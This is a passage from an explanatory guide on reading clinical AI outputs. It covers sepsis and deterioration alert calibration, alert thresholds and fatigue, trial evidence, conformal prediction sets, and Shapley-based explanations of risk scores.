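The choice of past cases also matters. If nurses acted on the alerts and prevented some deteriorations, the tool will appear to have overstated the risk. Wong and colleagues point out that the opposite bias is also possible. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which then help the patient meet the definition of sepsis and make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates at their four sites did not change after the new model came into use, so this effect was probably small there. Tuttle and colleagues used data from a silent period, when the software calculates scores without showing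 them to staff, which avoids both problems.

*Development and Validation of a NEWS2-Enhanced Multivariable Prediction Model for Clinical Deterioration* (Lo Conte, Fruscoloni and colleagues, 2025) reports a simple version of this table for 2,108 admissions to an Italian medical department. The model put patients into three groups, with predicted risks below 12%, from 12% to 52%, and above 52%. The actual rates were 9%, 31% and 61%. Each falls inside its group's range, but ranges this wide could hide large errors. Any calibration table also describes groups, so it cannot show how uncertain the estimate is for one patient. Showing that requires a range around the patient's score.

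Published studies often lead with a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event scored higher than a randomly chosen one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only ranking, so a tool can have a high AUC and still be badly calibrated or produce mostly false alerts.

### When the event is rare

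Suppose the tool moves to a ward where 10 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate instead of 50. It still flags 80% of those who will deteriorate and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. That gives 8 true alerts, 2 missed patients and 99 false alerts, so only about 7% of alerts are right, compared with 30% on the first ward. Total alerts fall only from 135 to 107, because most come from stable patients and this ward has slightly more of them.

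This is quick to work out using odds. An alert is eight times as likely for a patient who will deteriorate (80%) as for one who will not (10%), so it multiplies the odds of deterioration by eight. The odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19 on the first ward and from 1:99 to 8:99 on the second.

This can make using the tool worse than reviewing nobody. If missing a patient is as bad as doing 10 extra reviews, as assumed earlier, then reviewing all 107 flagged patients and missing 2 is as bad as doing 127 extra reviews, while reviewing nobody is as bad as doing 100.

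Real wards fall between these examples. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* reports a simulated trial on 17,441 past hospital stays, 557 of them with sepsis. The model raised alerts in 3,532 stays, of which 388 (11%) involved sepsis. Clinicians took sepsis-related cultures from 843 of the flagged patients within 48 hours of the first alert, more than twice the number who had sepsis, which suggests that an alert can be false by the study's definition and still point to a patient who needs attention.

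How common sepsis is at a hospital also affects the share of flagged patients who have it. In the results of Wong and colleagues, the new Epic model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, in Cleveland, with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. But 26% of the flagged patients in Oregon had sepsis, compared with only 20% at MetroHealth, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients in the analysis.

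### Moving the threshold

A hospital can change the threshold at which the tool sets off an alert, but it cannot easily change how rare an event is. Suppose the first ward admits 20 patients a day, or 1,000 patients over 50 days (100 twelve-hour shifts). The calibration table then shows the effect of each threshold.

| Alert at | Alerts | True alerts | Missed patients | Share of alerts that are right | Alerts per shift |
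|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 45 | 22 | 28 | 49% | 0.45 |
| 20% and over | 135 | 40 | 10 | 30% | 1.35 |
| 5% and over | 300 | 46 | 4 | 15% | 3 |

These figures assume one alert per patient. If each flagged patient set off three, the 20% threshold would produce about four alerts per shift.

Lowering the threshold from 20% to 5% adds 165 alerts, and only 6 of them are true. Staff would do 27.5 extra reviews for each extra patient found, which makes sense only if missing a patient is worse than doing 27.5 reviews. Overall, 15% of alerts at the 5% threshold are right, which is above the 10% needed to make a review worth doing, but that average includes patients whom the 20% threshold already flags. Raising the threshold from 20% to 50% saves 90 reviews but misses 18 more patients, or 5 reviews saved per patient missed. The 20% threshold is therefore the best of the three if missing a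 patient is as bad as doing between 5 and 27.5 reviews.

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports similar figures for an emergency department. Lowering the model's alert threshold from 5% to 3.6% raised the share of cases caught from 76% to 80% and false alerts from about 9.6 to 12 a day. The department's triage nurses, using their own process, caught 54% of cases with about 6.4 false alerts a day. Only about 6% of alerts were correct, both for the nurses and for the model at the 5% threshold. This share is low partly because severe sepsis is rare, which affects nurses and models alike.

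### What one total leaves out

Many hospitals use a much simpler score than Epic's. The UK's National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) gives points for seven routine measurements and adds them up to a total between 0 and 20. A total of 0 to 4 is low risk, 5 or 6 is medium, and 7 or more is high. These three invented patients all score 5 under the rules that Woolfe Loftus and colleagues reproduce.

| Measurement (points) | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
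|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 16 (0) | 22 (2) | 22 (2) |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% (0) | 94% (1) | 97% (0) |
| Extra oxygen | No (0) | Yes (2) | No (0) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 125 (0) | 130 (0) | 105 (1) |
| Pulse | 115 (2) | 85 (0) | 100 (1) |
| Consciousness | Newly confused (3) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) |
| Temperature | 37.0°C (0) | 37.2°C (0) | 38.5°C (1) |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 5 |

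Patient A's sudden confusion needs an explanation soon. Patient B might be recovering from pneumonia on a steady supply of oxygen, and patient C might have a new infection that is starting to affect the whole body. A nurse can tell from the total how urgently to respond, but not what to look for.

The total score also leaves out the direction of change. A score of 5 is usually good news if it was 9 yesterday, but not if it was 1. Cut-offs hide differences too, since a pulse of 111 gets the same two points as one of 130. NEWS2 has one safeguard against a misleading total, which is that a score of 3 on any single measurement should prompt an urgent review even if the total is low.

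Two patients with low scores can have very different risks, and a nurse may be able to tell them apart by something the score leaves out, such as whether each can get out of bed. In the Italian department, Lo Conte and colleagues found that 21% of patients who arrived with a low NEWS2 later reached 7 or more. The figure was 9% for patients who could manage daily tasks such as dressing and eating, and 27% for those who could not. The patients' median age was 81, so the gap may be smaller on a ward with younger people.

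Woolfe Loftus and colleagues asked 34 coronary-care nurses how they would assess a patient who was breathing fast but had a NEWS2 score of only 3. The median mark for the breadth and accuracy of their assessments was 5 out of 24. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show that the NEWS2 score narrowed the nurses' attention. Woolfe Loftus and colleagues also describe a trial in which nurses could adjust an early warning score up or down after examining the patient. Mortality within 30 days was no worse than with the standard score, which suggests that hospitals can safely restore some of the information the score leaves out.

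### Sepsis alerts in use

More alerts mean more patients to check, and the history of sepsis alerts shows how large that burden can become.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first Epic model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, when hundreds of US hospitals were already using it. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. The model's scores crossed the alert threshold in 18% of stays, but the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the model's AUC was 0.63.

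Even 12% overstates how useful the alerts were, because clinicians were already treating many of those patients, and a correct alert about a patient already on antibiotics changes little. Of the 6,971 flagged patients, 183 (about one in 38) had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the first model was 87% accurate overall, 63% accurate for predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% accurate for those made before they ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently learned to detect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

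The second version is better. Wong and colleagues compared both versions on the same 227,091 hospital and emergency visits, with thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Depending on the site, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. When the second version correctly flagged a patient, its first alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which is a blood test that helps diagnose sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

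Tuttle and colleagues show that the share of false alerts depends heavily on how the analyst counts them. When they used each patient's highest score, 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, or about six false alerts for every true one. They then checked every hour whether sepsis followed a recent high score within eight hours. It did in only 4% of cases, or 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, because the nurse has to respond without knowing which score will be the patient's highest.

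A competing system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), got a much better response. Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed it with nurses and intensive-care doctors, and in 2022 published a prospective study of its use in five hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts across 469,419 visits, about one for every 15 visits. Staff recorded an assessment of 89% of the alerts, 53% of them within an hour and 73% within three. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 38% of the assessed alerts led to a confirmed case.

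In *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, patients with sepsis were less likely to die when staff confirmed their alert within three hours, with an adjusted difference of 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). But response times were not randomised. Staff may have responded faster in well-staffed units or when a patient's sepsis was easy to recognise, and either could explain part of the difference.

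### What randomized trials have found

Randomized trials give firmer evidence that alerts can speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial in an emergency department where the software also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a Thai hospital, the share of patients treated within an hour rose from 60% to 68%, although the median time fell by only four minutes.

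The evidence on deaths is less clear. In the SCREEN trial, published in 2025, Arabi and colleagues introduced sepsis alerts in random order across wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alerts came from a simple rule based on breathing, blood pressure and mental state. According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died in hospital with the alerts and 3.1% without them. After adjusting for differences between wards and over time, the researchers estimated that the alerts reduced the risk of death by 15% (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

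The benefit therefore depends entirely on the adjustment. Some adjustment was necessary because the trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the wards using alerts had more than twice the share of patients with COVID-19. But even after adjustment, those wards had more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, more patients starting kidney dialysis and more *C. difficile* infections, which antibiotics can cause.

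CONCERN, a model used in US hospitals, predicts deterioration partly from how nurses chart, since worried nurses tend to record more. It shows a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list without interrupting anyone. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomized 74 hospital units and analysed 60,893 stays. The death rate was 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

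That result is harder to interpret because the analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. A death after an unplanned transfer to intensive care did not count, and such transfers were 25% more likely on units with the icon. Some of these transfers may have saved lives, but the transfers may also have removed some deaths from the count.

*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from displays of how each patient's risk was changing, combined with staff training. Patients in beds with the display had slightly more hours free of serious events, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of those beds, often to give sicker patients the display, which weakened the comparison.

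A prescribed response, such as the bedside meeting that followed each alert at Stanford, may help. But CONCERN changed no hospital procedures, so these trials do not show that one is essential.

### Alert fatigue and reasonable dismissal

Staff at one health system acknowledged 13% of their sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that, according to the TREWS researchers, staff usually respond to 6% to 45% of alerts. A low response rate can have two different causes, though people often call it alert fatigue.

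Alert fatigue means that staff respond less because there are so many alerts, even when the next one deserves attention. A dismissal is reasonable if staff make it because the alert isn't worth checking. On the ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, ignoring every alert more than doubles the total cost. On the ward where 1% deteriorate, the total cost is lower if staff ignore every alert than if they check them all. Better nursing could therefore fix a problem only on the first ward, even though staff behave the same way on both.

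The response rate alone cannot separate the two explanations, because TREWS had both a higher response rate and a higher share of correct alerts than the first Epic model. In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients, but NEJM Journal Watch notes that the nurses had been trained and were expected to acknowledge them. Acknowledging an alert also does not mean that staff acted on it. Only 14% of flagged patients had a lactate test within 12 hours of the alert, compared with 10% on wards where the alerts were silent.

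A hospital can use its own records to investigate how nurses respond to alerts. If nurses go to the bedside for most true alerts, and most of the alerts they skip are false, they are telling true alerts from false ones. If they respond less often to alerts with the same score on shifts with more alerts, volume is probably part of the problem, though the hospital should check that staffing and the share of correct alerts are similar across the shifts it compares. If they ignore nearly all alerts and nearly all are false, the hospital should change the alerts before retraining the nurses.

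### Cutting alerts and what it costs

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce alerts, but it also means missing more patients. On the invented ward, moving it from 20% to 50% cuts alerts by two-thirds but raises the number of missed patients from 10 to 28. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* cites a real sepsis model that flagged only 2% of patients without sepsis but caught only 26% of those who had it.

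A hospital can keep the lower threshold but sort flagged patients into tiers by score. Nurses could see the 45 patients above 50% immediately and the other 90 by the end of the shift. Every flagged patient stays on the list, but 18 of the 90 who wait will deteriorate. If nurses stop checking the lower tier on busy days, the threshold on those days is effectively 50%, even though the hospital didn't decide to raise it.

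Another option is to silence repeat alerts for a patient after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this, having found that silencing alerts for eight hours substantially reduced their number. But the share of correct alerts remained low, and silencing can hide important changes. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. They suggest that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silence the alerts that would have come closer to its onset. It might be safer to let a sharp rise in the score trigger a new alert during the silent period, though a hospital would need to test this.

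The software can also delay an alert until there is more evidence. At one hospital, TREWS held back each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, a change clinicians had asked for. Waiting should reduce false alerts, but staff lose some of the early warning that makes a prediction useful.

RWJBarnabas Health, in New Jersey, sent its alerts directly to a rapid response team, the specialists who go to deteriorating patients. Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* reports that deaths among high-risk patients in 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals adopted the system. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the team also went out more often. The study compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements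 in care could account for some of the fall.

Routing alerts to one team moves the work of checking them from many nurses to a few people, but the model still misses the same patients. A team covering ten wards like the invented one would get 13.5 alerts per shift. At ten minutes each, checking them would take over two hours, mostly spent on patients who would have stayed stable. During those checks, the team may be slower to respond when a nurse calls about a patient the model missed.

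## Reading uncertainty and lists of possible answers

The "confidence" shown with an alert may mean the chance that the patient will deteriorate, how firmly the data support that chance, or how often the model has been right about similar patients. These can point to different actions for the same patient, so the display should label which one it shows. When a model chooses among many possible answers, such as diagnoses, a designer can replace its single best answer with a list that gets longer when the model is less certain.

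### Three meanings of confidence

Suppose a patient on kidney dialysis arrives on the invented ward, where a review is worth doing if the patient's chance of deteriorating is above 10%. The display could show any of these figures.

| Figure | This patient | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 14% | Review now |
| Range around that probability | 3% to 40% | Repeat a blood test first |
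| Past dialysis patients with scores of 10% to 20% | 8 of 200 deteriorated (4%) | No review |

The nurse should rely mainly on the record of past dialysis patients. Their true rate at these scores is plausibly between 2% and 8%, so 14% is too high for this group. Without that record, 14% would justify a review, and the wide range would not change that if the nurse had to decide at once. The range becomes useful when the nurse can learn more before deciding. For example, if a quick blood test would probably move the estimate close to 3% or close to 40%, the result would show whether a review is justified.

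The record has a weakness too, because it depends on which patients someone counts as similar. This patient may also be over 80, and the record for that age group could support the opposite conclusion.

A figure for overall accuracy is much less useful. The ward's tool is right about 895 of 1,000 patients, so a display could truthfully show "90% accurate", even though a tool that never raised an alert would be right about 950.

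Many image and text models also give each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, which a display can show as a percentage. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that these scores often do not match how frequently the answers are right. Like risk scores, they need to be checked against past cases.

Even a well-calibrated probability is an average over everyone with the same recorded data. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 14% chance of deteriorating, and 14 of them do. Ten are newly confused, which is not in the model's data, and 7 of those 10 deteriorate. The risk is 70% for the confused patients and about 8% for the other 90. A nurse who notices the confusion should review the 10 and leave the 90, although the display shows 14% for all of them. Hullman and colleagues argue more generally that people with information the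 model lacks can do worse by trusting a calibrated probability over what they know.

### Ranges, error bars, dots and words

An interval gives the two ends of a range, and an error bar shows them as a line through the estimate. Readers often can't tell what the range describes. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,200 patients who stayed five days on average. The range for the average might be 4.8 to 5.2 days, while the range covering most patients might be 1 to 14 days. A bed manager who takes the narrow range as a forecast for one patient will allow far too little room for a shorter or longer stay.

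In 2020, Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman showed people the results of a treatment with error bars for either the average or individual outcomes. People who saw the narrower bars for the average overestimated the treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it.

Training in statistics does not reliably prevent misreadings. In 2005, Sarah Belia and colleagues asked published researchers to adjust a graph until the difference between two averages with error bars was just statistically significant. Many of the 473 who responded had serious misconceptions about what the bars meant. In 2014, Rink Hoekstra and colleagues gave 120 researchers and 442 students six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, and both groups endorsed more than three on average.

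A quantile dotplot replaces the range with a set of equally likely outcomes that people can count. Matthew Kay and colleagues designed it in 2016 for phone displays of bus arrival times. If three of a plot's 50 dots fall before 8:10, the bus has a 6% chance of arriving before then. In their experiment, people's estimates of these probabilities varied somewhat less with dotplots than with smooth curves.

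In 2018, Michael Fernandes and colleagues tested whether dotplots also improved decisions. Participants decided when to catch a bus, and their pay depended on how well they chose. With 50 dots, their expected earnings were 97% of the best possible, 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted time (95% confidence interval 2 to 8). Their choices were also more consistent. A cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the bus will have arrived by each time, did nearly as well. Written statements of the uncertainty did worse, and their results depended on which probability they gave.

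Later work makes it harder to name a best format. In 2021, Alex Kale, Matthew Kay and Jessica Hullman compared intervals, curves, dotplots and animated outcomes, each with and without a marked average. The designs that gave the least biased estimates of an effect's size did not lead to the best decisions. Marking the average also made people slightly discount the uncertainty.

Dotplots suit quantities that can take many values, such as a waiting time or the days until a pump fails. For a patient who will either deteriorate or not, a plot with 7 of 50 dots filled would show the 14% probability but not the range around it. Words such as "likely" take less space, but two nurses may interpret them as quite different probabilities, so the number should appear as well.

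### How conformal prediction builds a list

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the true one at a stated rate. Suppose a hospital wants lists that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, and it has 99 past cases that the model was not trained on.

1. For each past case, an analyst takes the score the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtracts it from 1. If the correct diagnosis scored 0.70, the error score is 0.30.
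2. The analyst sorts the 99 error scores from smallest to largest and uses the 90th as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.82.
3. For a new patient, the software works out an error score for every possible diagnosis and lists those at or below the cutoff. Here, that means every diagnosis to which the model gave at least 0.18.

If a new patient's scores are 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.25 for heart failure and 0.12 for a blood clot in the lung, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. If pneumonia scores 0.90, the set contains only pneumonia.

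The cutoff is the 90th score because the new patient makes 100 cases in total. If all 100 come from the same population, the new patient's error score for the correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct diagnosis is on the list. The 90% chance holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will usually produce longer lists.

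### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over many patients and many possible groups of past cases, but a hospital has only one such group. With 99 cases, its actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%, and with 999 it would be about 88% to 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may use too few past cases because the guarantee formally holds for any number.

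The average can also hide poor results for the patients staff most need to identify. On the ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, a list containing only "stable" for every patient would be right 95% of the time. It would meet a 90% guarantee but miss every patient who deteriorates.

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, study this problem in plant identification, where a few species are very common and many are rare. The standard method gives short lists but often leaves out rare species. An analyst can instead set a separate cutoff for each species, but a 90% guarantee then needs at least nine past cases of each. Any species with fewer has to go on every list, which makes the lists extremely long. One of their compromises divides each species' score by how common the species is, which makes rare species more likely to appear.

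Rare diseases raise the same difficulty. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using a set of possible answers to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. This is safe only if the set reliably includes those conditions when patients have them, and a high average rate of including the right answer does not guarantee that.

The guarantee also fails if new patients differ from the past cases, for example because the hospital has opened a new unit. And it does not apply to each individual list, since lists for difficult patients may contain the right answer less often than lists for easy ones. People still describe it as if it did. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, showed participants the message "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the list. A reader would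 naturally apply the 92% to the case on the screen.

### What happened when people used prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues recruited 600 people online, 450 of them for the main experiment. Participants named objects in photographs that appeared for about a fifth of a second, judged the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in Wikipedia sentences. They worked with no help, with the model's top three answers, or with a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer equally often.

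People were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three answers on all three tasks. On the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with three answers. The sets were also shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers. Their effect on speed was inconsistent, and they saved a statistically significant amount of time only on the names task.

Much of the benefit came from sets with a single answer, which amounted to a confident recommendation. But no group saw only the model's best answer every time, so the experiment cannot show that a list is better than one answer. On two of the tasks, the model alone did better than people using its sets. For example, it judged 67.2% of the emotions correctly, 8 percentage points more than they did. On the photographs, people with sets beat the model overall, but they tended to do worse than unaided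 people on objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

When the team gave a new group longer emotion sets, averaging 2.8 answers instead of 2.5, accuracy was 56.9%. The difference in accuracy between the two groups is small enough that it could be due to chance, but both groups did worse on comments with longer sets. Those comments were also harder, so length was probably only part of the reason.

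Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, included the missing comparison. They had 600 people label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw no predictions, the model's best answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set. Some images were like those the model had trained on, and the team made others unfamiliar by adding heavy blur, snow or frost. The table gives the estimated share of correct labels.

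| Images | Average set size | One answer | Ten answers | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The model's best answer was right for every easy image, so a longer list could only add wrong answers. On hard familiar images, short lists helped, but when the lists averaged about 52 labels, accuracy with them fell to 52.8%.

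A single wrong answer can mislead people. Among the hard unfamiliar images with shorter sets, the model's best answer was always wrong, and people who saw it were right less often than people with no help (16.9% against 23.6%). The sets still contained the right label for nine of the ten images, which explains much of their advantage. But the guarantee did not apply to these altered images, so a hospital could not count on the same result with unfamiliar patients. For the images with the longest sets, people with no help were right 52.2% of the time, and reading through 91 labels did not improve on that.

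The one-answer and ten-answer displays included the model's scores and the sets did not, so differences in the results may partly reflect the scores. People who saw ten answers or a set took slightly longer. Participants said they would pay an average of $1.70 to $1.84 to use the same display again, even though each display had raised earnings by less than $1.

### Choosing an answer from the set

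Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set does not show how to choose among the answers in it. With the 0.82 cutoff, a patient whose scores are 0.78 for pneumonia and 0.20 for heart failure gets the same set as one whose scores are 0.50 and 0.48. Intravenous fluids might help with severe pneumonia but harm someone with heart failure, so a doctor would want to know which of these two patients they are treating. A doctor who wants the best average result could use calibrated probabilities to weigh the two risks, but there is no single best rule for choosing from the set alone.

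A very cautious reader could consider the worst outcome each action might have under any answer in the set, then choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Here, this rule would mean withholding fluids if harming a heart-failure patient is the worse mistake, even when pneumonia is much more likely. On the ward, it would mean reviewing every patient whose set included "will deteriorate", however small the risk.

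That rule also doesn't account for answers outside the set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) proposes a version that does. Suppose a 95% set for a patient with chest pain contains only muscle strain and acid reflux. Under this version, the doctor assumes that the remaining 5% could all fall on the worst possibility, a heart attack. If missing a heart attack is as bad as 100 unnecessary blood tests, the expected harm of sending the patient home equals that of 5 unnecessary tests, so the doctor should do the test.

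Treatment decisions are harder still, because the outcome depends on what the doctor does. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) considers a separate set of likely outcomes for each action and examines what guarantee would justify choosing the action whose worst likely outcome is best.

Another response is to make people choose from the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and the model was right 85% of the time. Those who had to choose from the set were consistently more accurate than those who could also pick "Other" and give a different answer. People seem to have been bad at judging when to answer outside the set.

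When the set leaves out the right answer, a person restricted to it will get the case wrong, even if they would have got it right unaided. Suppose a person would get 76 of 100 cases right unaided, and the set contains the right answer in 90 of the 100. If 4 of the 76 are among the 10 cases where the right answer is missing, the person will now get those 4 wrong. To do better than before, they must get at least 77 of the other 90 right, up from 72. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) gives a way to limit how often this harm occurs, but finds that reducing it also reduces accuracy.

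The same approach worked for a series of linked decisions in a game. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people fought a simulated wildfire by choosing which burning square to put out. An AI agent limited the squares they could choose. At the best setting, people scored about 30% better than people playing alone and 2.3% better than the agent. The team picked that setting from more than 40 after seeing the results, so the small gain over the agent may be slightly overstated.

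These results do not transfer easily to nurses or caseworkers. The image labellers had little information besides the picture, but a caseworker may know from the phone call that the right answer is missing from the list, and forcing them to choose from it would discard that knowledge.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid this by having the person write a list first. The software then removes unlikely answers and adds ones the person may have missed, using one cutoff for answers on the person's list and another for the rest. Suppose a doctor's list contains the right diagnosis in 80% of cases. If the software keeps it in 95% of those cases and adds it in 70% of the others, the final list contains it in 76% + 14% = 90% of cases. The hospital can set the two rates separately, so it can require the software to keep a right diagnosis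 more reliably than it adds a missing one.

A follow-up, *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to a conversation. Users can decide, for example, that the software should keep an answer they have listed twice in a row. In tests on simulated medical conversations and with online participants solving picture puzzles, the software kept both kinds of error within the chosen limits, and changing the limits changed people's accuracy in predictable ways. But the software needs the right answer after each case, which a child-protection agency may not discover for years, if ever.

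*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) fixes the length of the list and lets the stated rate vary, which would suit a screen with room for only three diagnoses. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) use the list to select which experts' answers to combine, but they tested this only in simulations with existing human labels.

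### When to show a range or a list

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to review a patient, a calibrated probability shown next to the cutoff for action is more useful than a prediction set. The set can contain only "yes", "no" or both, and "both" could describe a patient at 20% risk or one at 80%. A range around the probability is worth showing when staff can respond by repeating a measurement, asking a colleague or waiting. If they have to decide immediately, the range mostly adds reading time.

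Prediction sets are most promising when there are many possible answers, most of the lists are short, and staff can check each candidate quickly. A pump technician with a list of three likely faults can inspect three parts. If the list has 40 faults, it might be better for the display to show that the case is unusual and leave the technician to investigate, because people in the image experiment did no better with the longest lists than with no help.

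Before using sets of possible diagnoses, a hospital should check how often they included each dangerous diagnosis for past patients who had it. If the sets included a lung clot for only 30 of 40 patients who had one, doctors must not rule out a clot because it is missing from a set. The hospital should then run a trial comparing the sets with the model's single best answer and its probability. In the main experiments so far, online volunteers mostly labelled pictures and short texts, so the results don't show whether a nurse with six other patients would read the sets at all.

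## Reading the reasons given for a score

Hospital displays often list a few reasons beside a risk score, such as a fast pulse or a need for extra oxygen. The list can help a nurse notice that the software is using a wrong or outdated reading, but it helps much less in judging whether the score is right. In most experiments so far, people liked getting reasons, but the reasons did little to improve their decisions.

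### How software shares out the credit

Many of these lists are feature attributions, which assign each input a share of the change in predicted risk. A common way to calculate these shares comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Software treats the inputs as the group's members and the change in predicted risk as the winnings.

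Suppose a patient is on extra oxygen (input A) and has a pulse of 115 (input B). With neither fact, the model predicts a 5% risk of deterioration, the average for the ward. With A alone it predicts 15%, with B alone 11%, and with both 25%. The credit for each input depends on which one the software adds first, so the method averages the credit over both orders.

| Order | Credit for oxygen (A) | Credit for pulse (B) |
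|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, then pulse | 15 − 5 = 10 | 25 − 15 = 10 |
| Pulse, then oxygen | 25 − 11 = 14 | 11 − 5 = 6 |
| Average | 12 | 8 |

The display would show 12 percentage points for oxygen and 8 for the pulse. These add up to the 20-point difference between the ward average and this patient's 25%. Shares calculated by Shapley's method always add up in this way.

The shares don't show how the inputs combine. Oxygen alone adds 10 points and a fast pulse alone adds 6, which together would bring the risk to only 21%. The other 4 points come from having both at once, and the method splits them evenly between the two inputs. A nurse who sees "oxygen +12, pulse +8" cannot tell that the model adds more for a fast pulse when the patient is on oxygen.

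Closely related inputs also split the credit. Suppose the record contains both "on oxygen" and the oxygen flow rate. Either one raises the predicted risk from 5% to 15%, and having both raises it no further. Whichever the software adds first gets 10 points and the other gets none, so each averages 5 across the two orders. Oxygen could then drop off a list of the top three reasons, even though the two inputs together still add 10 points to the predicted risk.

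With ten inputs there are over 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually samples some of them or uses a shortcut. To make a prediction when an input is missing, it often fills the gap with values from other patients, so the credit depends on who those patients are. If many of them have just had surgery and are on oxygen, this patient's oxygen will get less credit.

The numbers on the display may be in units other than percentage points. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) used a different attribution method and showed its results in standard deviations. In its example, a patient's oxygen level had a value of 4.5, meaning it raised the predicted risk by much more than a typical input did. A nurse could easily misread this as 4.5 percentage points of risk.

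### What a reader cannot conclude

Patients get extra oxygen because their lungs are struggling, so the model uses the treatment as a sign of illness. The 12 points for oxygen do not mean that oxygen caused the risk.

For the same reason, changing an input may lower the score without helping the patient. Some displays offer a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the inputs would have to change for the score to fall below a threshold. In Brown and colleagues' example, the patient would leave the highest-risk 5% with a slower pulse, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less delivered oxygen. Turning down the oxygen would help lower the score but could kill the patient. A nurse would know this, but the same mistake is harder to spot in other jobs. A caseworker might see that a family's score would be lower with fewer past reports, but deleting the reports would not make the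 child safer.

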